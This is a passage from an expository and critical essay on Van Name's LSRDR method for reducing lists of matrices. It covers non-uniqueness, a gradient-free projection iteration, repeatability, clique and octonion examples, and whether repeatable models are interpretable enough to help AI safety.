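R and S together have 2dn entries, and the X_j have d²r. For ten matrices with n = 100 and d = 5, this makes 1,000 entries in R and S and 250 in the X_j. The conditions X_j = RA_jS and RS = I give 275 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which leaves more than 700 free parameters. Many projections therefore produce the same X_j, and we cannot recover a particular P by solving for R and S. Van Name concludes that an LSRDR does not give a unique projection when dr is much smaller than 2n. In this example, dr is 50 and 2n is 200.

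The equations for G and H supply the missing conditions. Most projections that reproduce the X_j violate them, but U(V*U)⁻¹V* satisfies them and is easy to compute once gradient ascent has finished. The formula requires a simple dominant eigenvalue. For example, if each A_j consists of two identical diagonal blocks B_j, then the list B is a perfect reduction, but every eigenvalue of Γ(A;B) occurs at least twice. P can then keep the first block, the second, or a mixture of the two, and the A_j don't determine which.

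### An iteration without gradients

Van Name's 2025 algorithm searches for P, G and H directly. It needs a way to turn a matrix that is almost a projection into an exact one, and for this he uses the function

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

For a matrix Q, let f(Q) = 3Q² − 2Q³. If Q is diagonalizable, f(Q) has the same eigenvectors as Q, and f acts on each eigenvalue. A projection's eigenvalues are all 0 or 1, and f fixes both numbers. Its derivative is zero at both, so small errors shrink very quickly. Repeated application takes 0.1 to 0.028, 0.0023 and 0.000016, and takes 0.9 to 0.972, 0.9977 and 0.999984. Real eigenvalues between about −0.37 and 0.5 go to 0, and those between 0.5 and about 1.37 go to 1. Van Name writes f∞(Q) for the limit. Quantum chemists use the same polynomial, under the name McWeeny purification, to repair approximate density matrices.

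The algorithm starts with a random orthogonal projection P of rank d and random n×n matrices G and H. In each round, it applies Γ(A;PAP) to H and the adjoint operator to G, as in power iteration. It then uses the results to adjust P, with a small positive number t controlling the adjustment, and repairs P with s applications of f. Van Name reports that P typically converges at an exponential rate to a limit that does not depend on the random start. The limit can depend on t and s. When s is infinite, the limit is typically the projection of an LSRDR.

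He cites the contraction mapping theorem as motivation. If a function on a complete metric space brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, then applying it repeatedly leads from every starting point to the same limit. He does not prove that his iteration has this property, and for some inputs it does not. In the diagonal example, the projections onto the first and second coordinates both solve the equations for P, G and H, and an iteration that starts at either solution stays there.

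A related algorithm of his shows the mechanism with a single matrix:

P_(N+1) = f∞(P_N + t·E(P_N)).

Here E is typically a completely positive operator, and P_0 is again a random orthogonal projection of rank d. For small t, the iteration leaves P unchanged exactly when P commutes with E(P). Van Name finds that the image of the limit is spanned by the d leading eigenvectors of E(P). If E is a quantum channel, it preserves this subspace unusually well. When we send the state P/d through the channel and measure whether the output lies in the image of P, the result is yes with unusually high probability.

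For some operators we can prove that this simpler iteration makes steady progress. Suppose that E is completely positive and equal to its own adjoint, and let q(P) = Tr(P·E(P)). If t is small enough, the new projection P′ is the one that maximizes Tr(P′(P + tE(P))) among all orthogonal projections of rank d. Comparing P′ with P gives

q(P′) − q(P) ≥ (1/t − ρ(E))·‖P′ − P‖²,

where ‖P′ − P‖² is the sum of the squared absolute entries. If t is below 1/ρ(E), q never falls, and since q is bounded, the steps shrink to zero.

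The limit can still depend on the starting point. Van Name applies the iteration to a problem about an n×n matrix M with non-negative entries. The task is to find d positions such that, when M multiplies the vector with 1s in those positions and 0s elsewhere, the d largest entries of the product are in the same positions. The operator for this problem sends a matrix to the diagonal matrix whose diagonal is M times the original diagonal. If M is the adjacency matrix of two separate triangles and d = 3, either triangle is a solution. Exchanging the triangles does not change the operator, so random starts must lead to each equally often.

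When d is much smaller than n, storing P as a full matrix is wasteful. For n = 1000 and d = 10, P has a million entries, while its factors S and R have 20,000 in total. A version that Van Name added in May 2025 works with the factors throughout. One of his update rules replaces S by SRS and R by 3R − 2RSR, and the product of these new factors is exactly f(SR). If the program computes the d×d matrix RS first, it never has to form a matrix larger than n×d or d×n.

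The factors S and R can grow very large while their product SR remains a projection. To prevent this, the algorithm replaces S by S(I + Y) and R by (I + Y)⁻¹R, where Y is a small d×d matrix. This leaves SR unchanged, and the total squared size of the factors falls fastest when Y is a negative multiple of S*S − RR*, which is zero when S*S = RR*.

The three-matrix algorithm needs only E and E*, not the list A, because applying Γ(A;PAP) to H gives E(HP*)P* and applying the adjoint to G gives E*(GP)P. The algorithm can therefore be used on inputs that have no Kraus list. In June 2025 Van Name reported that it also works for positive operators that are not completely positive, as long as they are not too far from complete positivity.

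### How repeatable the results are

Van Name calls a training method pseudodeterministic if it typically produces the same model from different random starts. Two reductions count as the same if they differ only by a joint similarity and a constant factor, so comparing their entries would be misleading. If both generate the full matrix algebra, one can instead check whether their similarity score is 1. With the gradient-free algorithm, one can compare the projections P directly.

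Van Name's evidence comes from repeated runs. He reports that the LSRDRs of a given list are often all the same in this sense. When they are not, he expects only a few different ones, with the fittest the easiest to find. No one has proved this for any broad class of inputs, or proved that either algorithm for computing LSRDRs always converges.

Van Name described his procedure most fully for a related fitness function, which fits a completely positive operator to pairs of vectors. He generated the pairs at random, ran gradient ascent several times, and presumed that there was only one maximum if every run ended at the same one. A commenter asked whether he had tried to construct data with several maxima, since random data might behave better than some important special cases. He replied that he had not looked into this much because he had higher priorities. He found that the runs did not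 all end at the same maximum for real matrices when the operator had a single Kraus matrix. The fitness is then minus infinity on boundaries that divide the search space into separate regions, and a gradual search cannot cross them.

LSRDR also fails sometimes. In a one-dimensional reduction of matrices from a cryptographic problem, Van Name sometimes reached a poor local maximum and sometimes a good one, which was always the same. *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction of a collection of matrices* warns that the patterns it describes do not occur on all inputs and sometimes occur only in part. An apparent failure can also come from the way a search was run. In *When performing a dimensionality reduction on tensors, the trace is often zero*, Van Name at first wrote that his method worked poorly on one class of tensors, but he withdrew the statement in October 2023 after new experiments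 gave good results.

In a discrete version of the problem, P must be diagonal with d ones and n − d zeros, and the search swaps a one with a zero whenever this does not lower the fitness. Van Name reports that such searches typically take fewer than n steps and end at the same maximum. But finding the best P is NP-hard, because it includes the problem of finding large cliques, groups of nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other. No fast search can therefore always find the global maximum unless P = NP. Runs may agree only because one maximum is easy to find, and a better one may exist.

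Van Name advises users to treat three things as signs that LSRDR may be the wrong tool for their data: disagreement between runs, slow convergence, and real input whose complex reduction is not equivalent to a real one. Users can quickly check for the last problem by testing whether the ratios between the non-zero traces of the X_j are all real. He counts such warnings as an advantage over the singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix by a simpler one, which always returns an answer, even one that is useless for the purpose at hand.

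The advice makes sense for someone deciding whether to trust a particular reduction. But agreement between runs is little evidence about the method if one sets aside the inputs on which they disagree. It would be more useful to choose the inputs in advance and report the share on which independent runs agree. Van Name mostly says that agreement is typical and does not give failure rates.

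## What reductions contain, and whether that makes them interpretable

### Blocks of related dimensions

Van Name regards the d dimensions that the projection P keeps as a cluster of related dimensions. He contrasts this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the d-dimensional subspace in which a set of vectors varies most. The directions PCA selects need not be related to each other.

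Van Name tested the difference on artificial data. Each data point has 2k coordinates in two blocks of k, drawn as independent Gaussians with mean 0. In half of the points, the first block has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.1. In the other half, the variances are swapped. Every direction has variance 0.55 over the pooled data, so the subspace PCA returns depends only on sampling noise. Van Name turned each point v_j into the matrix A_j = v_j v_j* and computed a reduction with d = k. P was approximately the projection onto the first block.

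A short calculation explains the result. Let |Pv_j| be the length of the part of v_j that lies in the image of P. PCA maximizes the sum of |Pv_j|². For LSRDR, suppose that P is orthogonal and that H gives equal weight to every direction in its image, so H = P/d. Taking traces in the equation P·E(H) = F(X)²·H then gives

F(X)² = (|Pv_1|⁴ + … + |Pv_r|⁴) / d.

If P keeps the first block, |Pv_j|² is about k for half of the points and 0.1k for the rest. If P takes half of its dimensions from each block, |Pv_j|² is about 0.55k for every point. The average is 0.55k either way, so PCA cannot distinguish the two. But the average of |Pv_j|⁴ is 0.505k² for the pure block and 0.3025k² for the mixture, so the pure block has about 29% higher fitness.

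By symmetry, the second block does as well as the first, apart from sampling noise. Van Name's reported reduction is therefore one of two equally good answers, and it leaves out half the structure. PCA is also a weak comparison on this data, since fitting a mixture of two Gaussian distributions would separate the two kinds of points. Van Name writes that the matrices G and H represent a cluster "at least sometimes". He suggests using the rows or columns of a neural network's weight matrix as the vectors v_j.

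### Cliques in graphs

Van Name's most complete interpretation of LSRDR concerns graphs. In a graph with n vertices and a weight f(i,j) on the edge from i to j, each edge gets its own n×n matrix, with f(i,j) in row i and column j and zeros elsewhere. If a reduction keeps a set T of d vertices, P is diagonal with ones in the positions in T, and an edge's matrix stays nonzero only if both ends of the edge are in T.

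Let W be the n×n matrix of squared weights |f(i,j)|², and let W_T be the part of W with rows and columns in T. For each edge, Φ(A) takes the entry of U in position (j,j), multiplies it by |f(i,j)|² and adds the result to position (i,i). Φ(A) therefore ignores everything off the diagonal and multiplies the diagonal by W. Γ(A;X) and Φ(X) do the same with W_T, so both have spectral radius ρ(W_T), and

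F(X)² = ρ(W_T)² / ρ(W_T) = ρ(W_T).

Van Name observed that LSRDRs of such lists typically keep a set T of d vertices, and that T typically has the largest ρ(W_T) of all sets of size d. The diagonals of H and G then contain the dominant eigenvectors of W_T and its transpose, which give each vertex in T a weight.

ρ(W_T) measures how well connected T is. In an unweighted graph, the number of m-step walks that stay inside T grows like ρ(W_T)ᵐ. If the entries of W are instead the transition probabilities of a random process, the chance of staying in T for m steps shrinks like ρ(W_T)ᵐ. In a simple graph (undirected, unweighted and without loops), each row of W_T sums to at most d − 1. The spectral radius cannot exceed the largest row sum, and it equals d − 1 only if every two vertices in T share an edge. So if the graph has a clique of size d, the clique maximizes ρ(W_T).

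For example, take five vertices with the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, and let d = 3. The ten possible sets give

| Vertices kept | Edges among them | ρ(W_T) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | triangle | 2 | 1.41 |
| {1,3,4}, {2,3,4}, {3,4,5} | path with two edges | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| the other six sets | one edge | 1 | 1 |

The triangle wins. For the whole graph ρ(W) is about 2.21, so the triangle's similarity score is √(2/2.21) ≈ 0.95.

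The rule fails if d is smaller than the largest clique. With d = 2 in the same graph, it predicts that the reduction keeps a single edge, with F = 1. But the matrix P with 2/3 on the diagonal of its top-left 3 × 3 block, −1/3 elsewhere in that block, and zeros outside it has rank 2 and gives F² = 4/3. It spreads two dimensions evenly over the three vertices of the triangle. An edge of the triangle is not a local maximum, because turning the edge's projection slightly towards the third vertex raises F.

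We can prove a general bound. Let ω be the size of the largest clique in a simple graph. Rescaling and a joint similarity turn almost any list X into one for which X_1X_1* + … + X_rX_r* is the identity, so that ρ2(X) = 1. Let U be a dominant eigenvector of Γ(A;X), scaled so that its squared absolute entries add up to 1, and let y_i be the share of this total in row i. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

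F(X)² ≤ d · (sum of y_i y_j over all ordered pairs of adjacent vertices) ≤ d(1 − 1/ω).

The second step is a theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus published in 1965. When d ≤ ω, spreading d dimensions evenly over a largest clique reaches the bound. When d = ω, the bound is d − 1, and keeping only the clique's vertices reaches it, so no reduction of any kind does better than the triangle in the example with d = 3. When d < ω, no set of d vertices reaches the bound. Someone who wants to read a largest clique off the diagonal of P therefore has to choose the right d first.

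The best reduction may still be hard to find. In 2023 Van Name called LSRDR one more heuristic for the clique problem and expected it to fail on exceptionally difficult graphs. In 2025 he wrote that trained LSRDRs "can solve NP-complete problems such as the clique problem", though elsewhere in the same post he limited the claim to the average case. He gives no graph sizes, success rates or comparisons with other methods for either statement. The obvious comparison is with greedy search, which builds a clique by repeatedly adding a vertex connected to all those already chosen. In a large random graph with half of all possible edges, greedy search typically finds a clique about half as large as the largest one.

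### Octonions and qubits

Van Name has also applied LSRDR to lists that come from algebra. The octonions are an eight-dimensional number system in which the length of a product is the product of the lengths. Their multiplication is not associative, so matrices cannot represent it directly, but multiplying from the left by a fixed octonion is a linear map. If e_1, …, e_8 are perpendicular octonions of length 1, the maps v ↦ e_j v give a list of eight 8×8 matrices. Van Name found, though he had no proof, that the maximum fitness over real d×d matrices is √d and that P is then an orthogonal projection.

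Both findings follow from the equation for H, P·E(H) = F(X)²·H. For any octonion u of length 1, the products e_1u, …, e_8u are perpendicular and have length 1, so E(uuᵀ) is the identity. Therefore E(H) is the identity for every real positive semidefinite H with trace 1, and the equation becomes P = F(X)²·H. So P is symmetric, and taking traces gives F(X)² = d. This holds for every real reduction that has a simple, real dominant eigenvalue and meets the conditions under which we derived the equation.

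With complex matrices, Van Name's computations gave the values 2, 4, 2 + √8, 5.47, 6.20, 4 + √8, 7.26 and 8 for d = 1 to 8. He lists these as fitness values, but they must be squared fitnesses, because the original list has fitness √8 for d = 8. In a later experiment, he required the small matrices to be symmetric, antisymmetric or Hermitian. Of the 22 squared fitnesses he reports, 21 are rational or contain a single square root.

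Van Name takes such simple algebraic numbers as a sign that the method "behaves mathematically". But isolated maxima of a function built from whole numbers and roots always have algebraic values, so only the simplicity of the numbers is notable. They are most likely simple because of the symmetry of the octonions. A list of matrices from a trained neural network would have no comparable symmetry.

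The second example is a quantum channel on q qubits that picks one qubit at random and applies the completely depolarizing channel to it. For d = 1, a reduction is a list of numbers z = (z_1, …, z_r) that maximizes the spectral radius of the weighted sum M = z_1A_1 + … + z_rA_r relative to the length of z. Van Name found in selected cases that M is a multiple of a matrix with eigenvalues 0, 1, …, q, where the eigenvalue k occurs C(q, k) times. For one qubit, this matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 1, once each, which agrees with the earlier calculation for the depolarizing channel, where the best M was a projection onto a line.

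Van Name had not tried to prove the pattern, but for the global maximum the proof is short. M is a sum of matrices M_1, …, M_q, each acting on one qubit. The spectral radius of M is at most the sum of the spectral radii of the M_i, and ρ(M_i) is at most the square root of the sum of the squared absolute entries of M_i. Both bounds are equalities only if every M_i is a multiple of an orthogonal projection onto a line and the multiples all have the same phase. For a given length of z, the spectral radius of M is then largest when the multiples are equal. M therefore counts how many qubits are in the states that the M_i project onto, which gives the eigenvalues and multiplicities Van Name found.

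Van Name's variant for tensors (arrays with three or more indices) treats a tensor with k indices as a polynomial p of degree k in matrices X_1, …, X_r, and chooses the matrices to maximize ρ(p(X_1, …, X_r))^(1/k) / ρ2(X). For random complex polynomials, the trace of a product of m of the resulting matrices is often zero unless m is a multiple of k. This would happen, for example, if every X_j moved vectors from one subspace to the next around a cycle of k subspaces. The pattern does not always appear, and Van Name had no full explanation for it.

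### From repeatability to interpretability

Van Name's argument for LSRDR as a tool for AI safety starts from repeatability. If training always produces the same model from different random initializations, the model contains no information from the initialization, so anyone interpreting it has to explain only what comes from the data and the training objective. He concludes that such models are inherently interpretable.

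The first step requires runs from different starts to agree. Many developers make training repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices. *Learning to be Reproducible* (2026) points out that this reproduces a run without reducing the influence of chance, and another seed can give another outcome. Fixing the seed is therefore not enough to satisfy Van Name's definition. If the agreement he reports between runs holds for a given input, then the reduction contains no information about its start.

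Randomness can still enter through the data. In the two-block example, sampling noise determines which block is slightly better, so the result depends on chance even if the search always finds the global maximum. Van Name acknowledges that random information in the input can remain in a reduction.

Van Name also argues that a unique solution inherits the symmetries of its data. He proved a version of this for a related model, a completely positive operator fitted to pairs of vectors. If exchanging inputs and outputs leaves the data unchanged, the exchange turns a best operator into an equally good one, so if there is only one best operator, the exchange must leave it unchanged too. By the same reasoning, symmetric data can make a unique solution impossible. When the data contain two equally good blocks, or a graph contains two separate triangles, every best reduction keeps only one of them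 and breaks the symmetry, so there must be at least two best reductions.

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from a model having no leftover randomness to people being able to understand it. A linear model with a million coefficients can have a unique best fit that nobody can understand. An orthogonal projection of rank 100 in 4,096 dimensions takes about 400,000 numbers to specify, and knowing that it is unique is not enough to work out what its directions mean. In the graph and qubit examples, the coordinates already had a meaning before the method was applied.

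Uniqueness does not by itself make an LSRDR informative. The singular value decomposition is unique apart from repeated singular values, yet Van Name warns that its results can be useless.

Changing the objective can also make the result unique. In one of Van Name's classifiers, the term that rewards correct predictions typically leads to different models from different starting points, so he adds a regularization term to make the result repeatable. A strong enough penalty on large weights would make almost any model repeatable by pushing all its weights to zero, but the model would then be easy to understand only because it had learned nothing.

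Van Name reports an experiment to support his contrast between his models and neural networks. He trained two networks on random pairs of 32-bit strings to produce the second string of each pair from the first. He then used the similarity score to compare the vectors the networks computed from the same inputs. The score was lower than for random vectors, and he concluded that trained networks retain too much random information for anyone to understand them well.

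The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Random pairs contain no pattern, so the networks could only memorize them and had no common structure to discover. A network can also score below Gaussian noise because it computes a few unusually long vectors, without being any less similar to the other network. For two independent sets of normalized vectors, the numerator of the score is about r, the number of vectors, whatever their distribution, but the denominator grows with the average fourth power of the vectors' lengths.

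The general concern that networks vary has better support. *Learning to be Reproducible* cites earlier findings that small changes in initialization can greatly change a network's final performance. Glukhov, in *Position*, a 2026 paper on whether trained models have a stable identity, argues that modern architectures can realize the same function with different internal structures. An explanation of one network's internals may therefore not apply to another, even if the two behave alike. How much networks differ also depends on their training. Noise can drive networks from the same random start to different solutions, while pre-trained networks tend to reach the same one. An explanation of a single network can still be correct even if a second training run would have produced a different network.

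### Requests for a benchmark

Readers on LessWrong have asked Van Name for a more direct test. One asked what interpretability people gain from LSRDR and whether it was meant to replace neural networks in general. The same reader asked him to compare LSRDR's performance and interpretability with those of a transformer's word embedding, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. Even a result on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, would have been useful.

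Van Name replied with the argument from repeatability and pointed to his earlier mathematical examples. He added that a fair comparison should include tasks such as evaluating block ciphers and solving NP-complete problems in the average case. He did not supply the benchmark. The reader found the reply clarifying but advised him to open his posts with an application, such as his word embedding, and put the mathematics after it.

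That embedding comes from a method related to LSRDR that assigns a matrix to each word, in the hope that a matrix can separate the word's meanings. Van Name proved what the best embedding looks like for a text in which every word occurs exactly once. Such a text gives no evidence about how a word's meaning varies with context, and he thinks a similar proof for realistic texts is probably infeasible. Another reader asked him to show on a chart how to interpret an embedding of five words.

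Van Name acknowledges that the method can do little so far. Each X_j is a linear function of A_j, so an LSRDR lacks the layers of non-linear steps that make neural networks powerful. He reports repeatable multi-layer models for classification, word embeddings and the evaluation of ciphers, but no repeatable versions of convolutional networks or transformers. Repeatability is more fragile when the objective is more complicated. It is also harder to achieve when each update uses only a small random batch of the data, as is usual for large networks, so he thinks training might have to use all the data at every update.

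Van Name accepts some loss of performance in exchange for interpretability, and considers this trade good for safety. In 2025 he wrote that he did not know how far generalized LSRDRs could be developed without losing their repeatability. He suggests using them for narrow tasks or as components of larger systems if they cannot compete with neural networks.
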